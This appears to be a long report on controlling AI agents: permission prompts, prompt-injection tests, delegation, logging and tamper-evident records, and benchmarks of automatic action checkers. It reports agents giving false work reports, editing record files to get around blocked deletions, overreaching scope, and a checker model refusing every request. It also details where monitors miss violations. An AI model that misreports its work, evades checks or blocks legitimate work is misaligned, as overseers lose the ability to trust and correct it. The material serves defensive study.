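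A stricter version, which let agents read data but not change it, cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the success rate on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. Much of that protection came from refusing to do the work, so a low attack success rate is hard to interpret without the task completion rate.

### When a permitted action completes a forbidden workflow

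*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a person has to notice such a combination. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and specifies that the external auditor may receive only the totals. A supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a permission prompt that shows only this action gives the user no reason to refuse it.

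The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the permission prompt. Each volunteer judged six harmful and six legitimate requests, which gave 120 decisions of each type per version. Some harmful requests were recognisable from the action alone, while others became harmful only in combination with earlier steps.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
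|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

According to the last version, the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The version linked this to the relevant events, but the reviewer still had to decide whether the action broke the user's limits.

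Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. Rearranging it may have helped further, by 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either arrangement. Half of the requests were harmful, which probably made the volunteers more alert than an employee who sees one bad request a month.

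The study also tested software that traces where each file came from. When an agent creates a file from several inputs, the software treats the file as descended from all of them. It then compares the proposed action with the user's limits and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". In tests with two small language models, the software blocked actions it labeled "violation" or "unknown". Harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs with one model, and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

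The clearest evidence for considering earlier steps is that the software detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on them, but only 16 without its record of accumulated events. However, the software relies on complete records. When some were missing, blocking every unknown case reduced the completion rate for legitimate work to 76.7%.

### Violations that no single path contains

Even a complete record of one task may not be enough to detect a problem. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free but must not reveal why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the calendar has the same free slots, but the busy slot is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is fine by itself, but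 together they suggest that the assistant's choice depends on information it should not use.

The rule requires two runs with the same request and the same permitted information to disclose the same things. A single run can't break the rule because it always matches itself. Any monitor that examines one run at a time, however capable, must therefore either raise false alarms or miss every violation of this type.

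Nine language models also judged the scheduling runs step by step. Eight never blocked a step in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked a step in three of 30, about as often as it objected to harmless runs. When the models received both runs together, eight flagged the violation every time and one did so in 17 of 30 trials.

Tracking what an agent discloses over a whole run can prevent failures that checks on individual actions miss. In 22 of 60 runs, one agent disclosed more of a calendar in total than the user had agreed to. Checking each action against the task's purpose only reduced the failures to 20, while keeping a running total of disclosures eliminated them without blocking any harmless runs.

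It is unclear how often agents commit the violation that only a comparison reveals, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not commit it in 80 trials. A designer can also prevent it by giving the assistant only the free and busy times, not the reasons for them. This is another use of least privilege, but it also keeps the assistant from using the reasons when they would help. Detecting group-level discrimination in recruitment similarly requires comparing many decisions.

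### How delegation makes a task look authorised

Delegation can hide the most important part of the path, the user's original request. Suppose an engineer tells the operations agent to free up space, and the agent instructs a subordinate agent to permanently delete a specific shared folder. The engineer's vague request would not authorise that deletion, but the subordinate's permission checker receives the agent's instruction in place of a user's message, so it treats the deletion as explicitly requested. In Claude Code's auto mode, an explicit request can override a soft deny rule.

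Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when an agent delegates a task, while the instruction is still recognisable as the agent's own choice. The classifier runs again when the subordinate agent returns its results, because planted text may have misled the subordinate during the task. If this second check finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results, but by then the subordinate has already acted.

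The problem is harder when agents belong to different companies. Many of these agents communicate through Agent2Agent, a protocol developed by Google. According to Lotfi and colleagues, an agent using it can identify only its immediate caller and may lack information about who started the task or what that person allowed. Standards exist for passing on a signed record of the delegation, but the protocol makes such protections optional. Surapani and colleagues find a similar gap in the access controls of the large cloud providers, where a storage service can identify the agent but not the limits its user set.

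*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends giving each subordinate agent narrower permissions than the agent above it and checking authorisation again at every privileged action. Narrower permissions limit the damage, but they would not prevent the deletion in the example if the subordinate still had access to that folder. Checking authorisation again would help only if the software compared the deletion with the engineer's own words rather than the agent's version of them.

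Stopping the main agent may not stop the task, because its subagents can keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown signal pass automatically to every subagent, and that each one have a time limit in case the signal fails.

### How small risks add up

A risk that looks negligible for one action can become large over thousands. Suppose one in 10,000 proposed actions is dangerous, and the permission checker misses 17% of those, the miss rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode on real overeager actions. The chance that any one proposed action is both dangerous and missed is 0.0001 × 0.17, or 0.000017. Over *n* actions, the chance that at least one gets through is:

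1 − (1 − 0.000017)ⁿ

| Proposed actions | Average number of dangerous actions let through | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.017 | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 1.7 | 82% |

If ten engineers each had an agent that proposed 500 actions a day, the agents would propose 10,000 actions in two days and 100,000 in twenty. The rate of dangerous proposals is invented, and it affects the result as much as the miss rate does. If it were one in 1,000, the chance that at least one dangerous action gets through would already be 82% after 10,000 actions.

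Halving the miss rate would reduce the chance of missing at least one dangerous action over 100,000 actions from 82% to 57%. Making the actions reversible could help more. If people noticed and reversed nine in ten of the dangerous actions in time, the chance of at least one permanent loss would be 16%, even with the original checker.

#### Why the actions are not independent

The formula assumes that misses are independent, but they often have a common cause. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. If it misreads "clean up the storage" as permission for one deletion, it will probably allow the next nine. An agent may also retry a blocked action in another form, and an attacker who finds wording that gets past the classifier can reuse it.

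Suppose misses always come in groups of ten. Over 100,000 actions, the average number of dangerous actions let through is still 1.7, but the average number of groups is 0.17. The chance of at least one miss falls from 82% to about 16%, but each failure deletes ten folders instead of one. A company that looked only at the lower percentage would underestimate how bad a failure could be.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses the same formula for the chance that at least one of several agents escapes control. If the escapes are not independent, the chance can lie anywhere between the probability for a single agent and the sum of the probabilities for all of them, up to a maximum of 100%. For the 10,000 actions in the table, the equivalent range is almost zero to 17%. For 100,000 actions, the sum exceeds 100%, so the range provides almost no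 information.

Adding a second checker also helps less if it tends to miss the same actions as the first. If two checkers each missed 17% of dangerous actions independently, both would miss only 2.9%, and the chance of at least one dangerous action getting through over 100,000 actions would fall from 82% to 25%. But Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, found that two copies of one model failed together on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. With that much overlap, both checkers would miss about 16% of dangerous actions, and the chance of one getting through would fall only to 80%. The experiment tested agents doing tasks rather than permission checkers, so the overlap between checkers may differ. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different company did not clearly reduce it further.

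#### What this means for acceptable risk

Article 9 also applies to the overall residual risk, so the recruitment agent's provider can't rely only on a low error rate per action. It also has to estimate how many actions customers will run, how errors cluster, and how much harm each error does. An 82% chance of one wrong score that a recruiter corrects the same day may be acceptable, while a 16% chance of sending hundreds of CVs to the wrong people probably isn't.

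Kaptein and colleagues suggest that an organisation set a risk budget, which limits the expected number of tasks that violate a policy across all its agents. They present continuous monitoring against this budget as a way to implement Article 9. The budget has the advantage of counting whole tasks, but it treats a misdirected interview invitation like a leaked medical record unless somebody weights violations by severity. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) proposes a way to calculate the risk that remains along a path. The method still relies on values that experts assign and doesn't yet cover several agents working together.

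A risk that a provider accepted at launch may also become unacceptable as use grows. With the example figures, a customer that runs 1,000 actions a month has a 1.7% monthly chance of a miss, while a hundred such customers have an 82% chance of at least one miss among them. The provider could state its assumed volume in the instructions and reassess the risk when customers exceed it.

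## What agents log and what the logs can prove

A provider can count its agent's actions and errors only if something records them. Articles 12 and 26 of the EU AI Act cover logging for high-risk systems, but let the provider decide most of what each entry contains. An engineer looking for a fault can usually trust her own company's log, but a rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know whether the employer's log is true, complete and unchanged, which is much harder to establish.

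### The record of one action

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a record with eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information behind it, the software versions, and the source of any delegated task. The invented example below adapts this record to a rejection email from the recruitment agent and adds the risk class and the version of the agent's memory.

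| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Number 4,417; request made on 14 March 2028 at 10:02:14 |
| Task | Task 88, step 212 |
| Agent | Recruitment agent, using its own account |
| Acting for | Recruiter R-07, with no other agent in between |
| Request | "Reject everyone who scored below 60 for the payroll post" |
| Information used | Score of 61 from record 3,960; CV file with hash a71e… |
| Proposed action | Tool: send email. Recipient: applicant 218. Text: rejection template 3 |
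| Risk class | Irreversible, outside the company, regulated data |
| Checker's verdict | Ask a person, because rule 12 requires approval for every rejection |
| Human decision | R-07 approved a batch of 60 at 10:01:40; the prompt showed names but not scores |
| Action carried out | Same as proposed |
| Result | Mail server accepted message 7731 at 10:02:15 |
| Versions | Model M-12, instructions 14, email tool 3, policy 7, memory snapshot 31 |
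| Integrity | Hash of record 4,416; hash of this record |

An investigator could find the mistake here in minutes. The recruiter wanted to reject applicants who scored below 60, but this applicant scored 61. The record also shows that the permission prompt left out the scores, so the recruiter had no chance to notice the mistake.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of the record because it varies between models and versions, it can raise privacy problems, and some model providers may forbid customers to log it.

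The arguments of a tool call matter as much as the tool's name, since "sent an email" is of little use without the recipient. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that a draft internet standard for agent identity omits such arguments from its minimum list of log fields. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that favours writing each record when the event happens. An agent that crashed after sending 40 of 60 emails would leave no record of them if it compiled its log only at the end of the task.

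According to OpenAI, Codex can export logs of users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results, use of outside tool servers, and network requests that its proxy allowed or denied. OpenAI's published configuration turns on prompt logging. Ordinary security logs record that a program started or a file changed, but rarely why. When these ordinary logs trigger an alert about Codex, an AI agent at OpenAI compares the original request with the actions and approvals that followed. Its analysis helps the security team separate expected behaviour and honest mistakes from activity that needs escalation.

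### Detecting later changes

OpenAI uses these logs to investigate its own agent. They would be weaker evidence in a dispute with an outsider, because an administrator can usually edit an ordinary application log without leaving a trace. Such logs are also hard to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log for one policy check, only one of the 79 entries returned was relevant. A search of a dedicated field returned only the right entry.

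The usual protection against editing is a hash chain. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a fixed-length value, and nobody has published a practical way to find two different inputs with the same value. Each entry's hash covers its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here *rᵢ* is the content of entry *i*, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous entry's hash, ‖ joins the two, and *H* is the hash function.

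A toy hash function, far too weak for real use, shows how this works. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds a number assigned to the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0, and the second entry's number ends in the applicant's score.

| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Number after a change | Hash after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the CV | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
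| Agent gives a score of 61 | 561 | 445 | 538 | 422 |
| Agent emails a rejection | 290 | 405 | 290 | 244 |

Suppose someone at the employer later changes the score from 61 to 38, so that the rejection looks correct. The second entry no longer matches its hash of 445. If the forger replaces that hash with 422, the third entry no longer matches its own hash. The forger can recalculate that hash too, which makes the chain consistent again, but the chain now ends in 244 instead of 405. An auditor will notice only if somebody outside the forger's control kept a record of the 405.

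A digital signature shows which cryptographic key signed an entry. Someone without the key can't forge the signature, but an employer that holds the key can rewrite the hash chain and sign it again. Stronger designs therefore regularly send the latest hash to an outside auditor, a timestamping service or a public blockchain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these layers by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone revealed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later hash depended on it. It also never revealed forks, in which someone keeps two consistent histories and shows them to different auditors. Committing to one combined hash for every 100 entries made changes to the last entry detectable, and publishing those hashes on a blockchain exposed the forks.

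The full system took a median of about 48 millionths of a second to record an event and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 millionths and 272 bytes for plain logging. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that hash-chained recording was 93 times slower than adding entries to a simple list, but one processor core still handled about 44,600 events a second. An agent's model calls take far longer than recording an event, so speed is a poor reason to keep an editable log.

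#### Mandato

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) combines a hash-chained log with signed permissions. A person or organisation signs a "mandate" that lists the tools an agent may use, the permitted arguments, any limits on quantity, and an expiry date. The mandate also specifies whether each type of call runs automatically, needs confirmation or is forbidden. For example, a mandate might allow the recruitment agent to send up to 400 rejection emails in total, only to applicants for the payroll post and only with confirmation.

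A proxy sits between the agent and its tools. It checks every call against the mandate using fixed rules, without a language model, and denies anything the mandate doesn't cover. It then logs the time, the call, the version of the mandate, the decision, the result of each rule check and the chained hash. An auditor can therefore see which clause permitted an action. Racioppi plans to have an outside service timestamp the chain regularly. Under EU rules on electronic signatures, a qualified timestamp would give the chain a legal presumption of integrity.

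Racioppi gives targets but no measured results because the system was still being built. For 95% of automatically approved calls, the delay should be no more than 5% of the median time a tool takes to run. The log should contain every call, even after crashes, which depends on tool servers refusing every connection that doesn't come through the proxy. Racioppi also acknowledges that an operator could suppress an entry before the next timestamp.

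### False and missing entries

A hash chain shows that a log entry has not changed since the software wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the software logged every action. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with the programming agent aider. They made its harness omit the model's reply from 14 records and add an invented sentence to 14 others, and the harness's own hash chain verified all 28. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

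Entries can also go missing without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, another programming agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. These rejections left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in the saved records revealed the gaps.

Reading the log more carefully helps only a little. An AI examiner with few false alarms detected 49% of the records that researchers had altered in one place, and panels of three people detected 37%.

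A second, independent record works much better. Dai and colleagues logged the traffic between harness and model, and the processes the harness started, in a ledger the harness could not change. Software then looked for entries that appeared in only one of the two logs. Using rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tasks were programming jobs lasting at most seven minutes, and the method assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. For the recruitment agent, the mail server and the applicant database could supply the independent record if other teams run them.

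Zhao explains why an agent's own log can't support a claim such as "a recruiter approved every rejection email". An agent that sent 60 approved emails would produce the same log as one that also sent a 61st without approval and left it out of the log. An auditor who reads only the log can't tell whether the claim is true, and signing the log doesn't help.

Disproving the claim takes less evidence. One email from the agent in the mail server's records is enough if a complete approval log contains no matching approval. If the company has lost the approval log for the hour when the email was sent, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", because the lost log may have contained the approval.

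### The agent's report and the real effect

An agent's own summary of its work is even weaker evidence. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports. In one, the agent said it had repaired a database, although its code discarded every command meant to create the missing tables. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that reported that tests had passed, although its log contained only file reads and text searches.

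The result field should therefore come from the system the action affected. For a deletion, the storage service can list the folder's contents before and after. In the rejection example, the mail server supplied the result, but its acceptance of the message doesn't prove that the applicant received it. If the email later bounces, the software should add a linked entry and leave the original unchanged.

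Software can also compare an agent's report with the record of its actions. A detector built by Yang and colleagues scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports. The detector depends on that record, so a harness that drops tool calls from the record could make a true report look false.

### Agents, users and companies

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that when an agent uses a person's login, later logs don't show which of them acted. If the recruiter denied rejecting anyone, the mail server's log could not show whether the recruiter or the agent had sent the rejections. The example record therefore has separate fields for the agent and the person it acts for.

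An agent's record of a user's approval may not prove that the user gave it. In a case that Zhao constructed, an agent's chat window recorded a user's confirmation of an email, but the company's authorization server held no approval for that recipient and attachment. The agent's own interface had written the record, which therefore showed only that the interface had registered a confirmation under the user's account. A signed approval is stronger evidence, but Surapani and colleagues point out that it proves which key authorised a task without proving that the key's owner intended every action that followed.

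When one agent delegates to another, each record needs an identifier for the whole task and a link to the record of the delegation. *SARC* (2026) would require the main agent's log to include who requested, planned and carried out the subordinate's action, and under whose authority. An investigator who had only a summary ("the email agent rejected 60 applicants") couldn't tell whether the recruiter or the main agent had set the cut-off for rejection. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

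When an agent run on one company's model harms another company, the evidence needed to trace it may be split between them. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the victim can observe the agent's actions, while the company hosting the model has logs of its prompts and the customer's account. Neither can easily match its evidence to the other's. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators identified the source only when the two companies' separate inquiries connected.

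Chocron and colleagues propose placing a distinctive piece of text, such as an unusual reference code, where the agent will read it. An authorised body then asks the model's host to search its logs from a short period for that text. An attacker could remove or reword the text, so the researchers also use features that the agent needs for its task, such as the combination of a web page's subject and layout. The method doesn't work if the attacker runs the model on private computers.

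### Snapshots, replay and drift

Even a truthful record may not explain an action if the agent has changed since. Suppose the recruitment agent rewrites the notes in its long-term memory every week. An investigator who opens the memory in June can't tell what it contained in March. *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls this a structural gap, which nobody can fill afterwards if the software didn't preserve the history. A snapshot is a saved copy of the agent's instructions, tool definitions, policy and memory, with a version number that each action record can include.

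Snapshots make live reruns possible, in which the agent performs the task again in a test environment. The result may differ because models give varying answers and hosting companies update them, so *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) treats each rerun as a new experiment.

A recorded replay reproduces the agent's original path by returning saved answers instead of making new model and tool calls. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a design in which software hashes each complete request and looks up the answer saved under that hash. A replay reconstructs what happened, but can't show how the agent would have treated a different CV. If a changed program makes a request with no saved answer, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system stops and reports an error.

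Saving every file isn't enough to make an agent's decisions replayable. In *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), an AI auditor worked from 44 records of agents developing financial strategies. It could replay all 44 decisions when the files were ordered by stage and linked to each other, but none when the same files were in no particular order.

Live reruns can also reveal drift, a gradual change in how a deployed agent behaves. Suppose the employer keeps 200 test CVs and runs the agent on them every month. In January the agent rejects 120, and repeated runs give between 118 and 122 rejections. In June it rejects 138, which is unlikely to be chance. The employer restores the agent's January memory but keeps June's model, tools and instructions. If rejections fall to 121, the memory accounts for most of the change.

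A total can hide drift when errors cancel out, so it also helps to compare individual actions. *DriftGuard* (2026) checks whether a stored memory changes the agent's choice of tool, the arguments it supplies or the structure of its plan, and then whether the change affects security or the task's outcome.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) separates the effect of biased memories from the effect of having any memories at all. It measures drift as the rate of worse tool use with biased memories minus the rate with neutral ones. If those rates were 30% and 5%, for example, the drift would be 25 percentage points. The study found drift in every model tested.

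These comparisons are possible only while the old components are available. An employer can keep its own instructions and memory, but it can't restore a hosted model that the vendor has withdrawn. Missing versions can also have legal consequences, since Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent whose drift can't be traced can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements.

### Personal data in the logs

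Data minimisation also limits what an employer may log. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, warns that keeping data "just in case" can conflict with data minimisation. People's rights to see, correct or erase their data can extend to an agent's memory and logs. Excessive logging can also amount to intrusive monitoring. The example record shows exactly when a recruiter approved a batch, so a manager could use a month of such records to measure how fast she works.

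An employer can reduce the conflict by storing a reference to a document instead of a copy, as Fatouros and colleagues recommend for sensitive evidence. The log entry points to the CV in the applicant database, where the employer can control access to it and delete it on schedule. If the entry also contains the file's hash, an applicant who still has the file can prove that it is the version the agent read.

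Racioppi's design similarly replaces sensitive arguments with hashes, so that the company can later reveal a value and prove it is the original. The software should add a secret random number before hashing a short value. Otherwise, anyone who saw the hash of a score between 0 and 100 could find the score by hashing all 101 possibilities.

Some evidence has to stay readable, at least for a while. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each entry with its own key, so that an employer can give an auditor access to only three entries out of a thousand. *aiAuthZ* (2026) deletes the encrypted content after a set period but keeps the entry. The chain can still be verified because the hash covers a fingerprint of the content rather than the encrypted text.

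Whether this counts as erasure under data protection law depends partly on what remains. "The agent rejected applicant 218 on 14 March" is still personal data if another file links the number to a name. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, deleting an entry's key does not erase the entry, because the key can be derived again from the key for its whole batch. The employer must destroy the batch key too, after re-encrypting any other entries it needs to keep.

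Memory snapshots make deletion harder, because a note about one applicant may remain in 30 old copies after the employer has removed it from the live memory. The employer can avoid this by keeping notes about individuals in a separate store and putting only references to them in the snapshots. But once it deletes a note, a live rerun from an old snapshot may no longer give the original result.

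## Tests of automatic action checks

A permission checker is supposed to stop a harmful action before it happens, whereas a log helps people investigate it afterwards. To measure how well a checker works, testers give it proposed actions that they have already labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and count two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions that it lets through. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. Both rates are needed to judge a checker, because one that blocked every action would have a miss rate of zero.

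Published miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode range from under 6% to over 80%. Most of that spread comes from how the testers decided which actions were unacceptable.

### The makers' own tests

Anthropic tested the two-stage classifier behind auto mode on three sets of actions and published the results in March 2026. The first set contained 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work. The second contained 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or somebody had later flagged. The third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, for example by pushing code to an untrusted destination or putting a password in a web address.

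| | False blocks in ordinary work | Misses among real overeager actions | Misses among artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage re-examines only flagged actions, so it can reduce false blocks but not misses. Suppose agents propose 100,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. On average, the first stage alone would block about 8,500 harmless actions and miss 0.7 dangerous ones, while both stages together would block about 400 harmless actions and miss 1.7 dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore accepts roughly one more missed dangerous action in exchange for about 8,100 fewer false blocks. Even with both stages, only about eight of the roughly 400 blocked actions would be dangerous, so a user who assumes that a block is a mistake would usually be right.

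Most of the misses that Anthropic examined concerned consent rather than danger, because the classifier accepted weak evidence that the user wanted the action. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as consent to a force-push. An earlier approval of a similar action could also mislead it. The engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. People rarely spell out every step they want, so a classifier that insisted on exact wording would block a lot of legitimate work.

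The 17% is a rough figure, since about nine misses in 52 actions is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 30%. The engineers also used this set to tune the first stage, so the classifier may do worse on new cases. The set contains only overreach that somebody noticed, which excludes cases where an agent broke a limit nobody had mentioned and nobody spotted it.

OpenAI tested Auto-review mainly on artificial cases, because its own traffic contains few dangerous actions. In April 2026 Trębacz and colleagues reported that it denied 90.3% of artificial overreach cases, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. Of the real requests to act outside the sandbox that users had approved, it approved 99.1%.

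That second figure measures agreement with users, and some users approve commands without understanding them. If the reviewer refused a harmful command that an employee had carelessly approved, the refusal would count as an error.

Auto-review also denied 99.3% of cases in which planted instructions led the agent to run outside code, reveal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when the test included destructive deletions and data tampering. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because it rated them too minor to block, and the researchers often agreed. OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate on overreach can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because OpenAI used artificial cases, Anthropic used 52 real ones, and neither company tested its checker on the other's cases.

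Outside testers have since attacked both products. Anthropic says that red-teaming by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, led to changes that cut auto mode's miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts per model succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without auto mode's safeguards, so the result is little evidence of how well the checker works. The same test is more informative about Auto-review, which cut the success rate against an OpenAI model from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards.

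### AmPermBench

In April, independent researchers tested auto mode on harder cases, in which the request leaves the agent room to overreach (Ji, Li and colleagues, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). Auto mode was still a research preview then and did not become generally available until 10 July (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026).

Their benchmark, AmPermBench, covers four kinds of operations work: cancelling computing jobs, restarting services, deleting stored files, and deleting branches (separate lines of work in a programming project). For each kind, the researchers varied how specific the request was (four levels), how many targets it might match (four levels), and whether those targets were low or high impact. That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 prompts for each kind, or 128 in total.

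One prompt is a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The answer key lists the job the agent may cancel and several similar ones it must leave alone. The agent worked in an isolated environment with simulated tools and attempted 253 changes. Another model, Claude Opus, then compared each attempted change with the answer key and labeled it. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

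| Actions | Unacceptable actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier examined | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The result in the last row follows from auto mode's design, which lets an agent edit files in the project folder without a check. In the benchmark, some of those files recorded which jobs, services and stored objects existed. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored object, it often edited the record instead. Editing a local list would delete nothing in most cloud storage, so the result exaggerates the danger there. It is realistic for companies that keep a description of their servers in a project file and use software that adds or removes servers to match it.

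The 70.3% reflects more directly on the classifier, which examined these actions and still allowed them. It seems to have reacted to signs of danger. For high-impact targets, such as those in a production system, false blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while misses fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. The classifier also missed a larger share of out-of-scope actions when the request concerned a single named target (94.4%) than when it was broadest (77.6%), though differences between the kinds of work explain part of this. Ji and colleagues suspect that it treats batch operations as risky without checking whether the user authorised each target.

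Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%. The researchers ran each prompt once, with one agent model, and deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. They warn against applying their rates to ordinary work.

### Three products on the same tasks

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same 128 tasks for *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They recorded every action each agent submitted to its checker and the checker's decision. Software labelled the actions from the answer key, without a model's judgement.

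| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The table doesn't rank the checkers fairly, because each one judged its own agent's proposals. Comparing the two columns for each product is more informative. Codex blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the authorised ones, Qwen Code blocked 20% and 31%, and Claude Code blocked 46% and 37%. None of these within-product differences was statistically significant, so the results give no good evidence that any of the checkers could distinguish out-of-scope actions from authorised ones.

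The researchers also ran 244 banking and messaging cases that contained planted instructions. From these they obtained only false-block rates, which were about 12% for Claude Code, 0.7% for Codex and 13% for Qwen Code. Every out-of-scope action in the study came from an ordinary request.

Yang and colleagues then looked for the rule that each out-of-scope action had broken. For 132 of the 143 actions, the rule appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool outputs. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files belonging to a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit. Ji and colleagues had described their answer key as a mechanical application of the limits in each prompt, but the later count suggests that many of the limits it applied were only in the key.

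#### Why a stronger checker did not reliably help

The researchers sent the recorded requests again, first to each product's usual checker model and then to a stronger one from the same company. With the stronger model, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24 because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On 224 authorised actions from the cases with planted instructions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

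A better model still can't apply a rule that nobody gave it. If a user asks an agent to delete old files, they could mean all the old files or only their own, and more careful reasoning doesn't settle which. OpenAI's engineers found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and the user's intention, but their test cases presumably contained more evidence of each than a request like this does.

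To compare models directly, Yang and colleagues also gave 227 of the recorded actions to nine models under the same procedure. Miss rates, the share of out-of-scope actions a model failed to block, ranged from 29% to 87%. The configuration that best separated out-of-scope actions from authorised ones missed 29% of the former and blocked 30% of the latter. Adding facts about the targets didn't reduce misses overall. The average miss rate was 58% with the usual information, 62% with tool outputs added, and 59% with each target's owner and status added as well. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague, for example, helps only if the user has put colleagues' files off limits.

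Claude Code's usual checker also gave different results when the test was repeated, missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions in three rounds (42% to 67%). A difference of a few percentage points between two products in a test of this size is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

### Why the makers' results look better

The checks' developers mostly tested them on actions with visible signs of danger. A command that sends a password to an unknown website looks suspicious whatever the user said, and Anthropic's classifier missed few such leaks. In Anthropic's later comparison with human testers, auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands. But a command that cancels a colleague's job looks the same as one that cancels the user's own. To block it, a checker needs information showing who owns the job and that the user meant to exclude other people's jobs.

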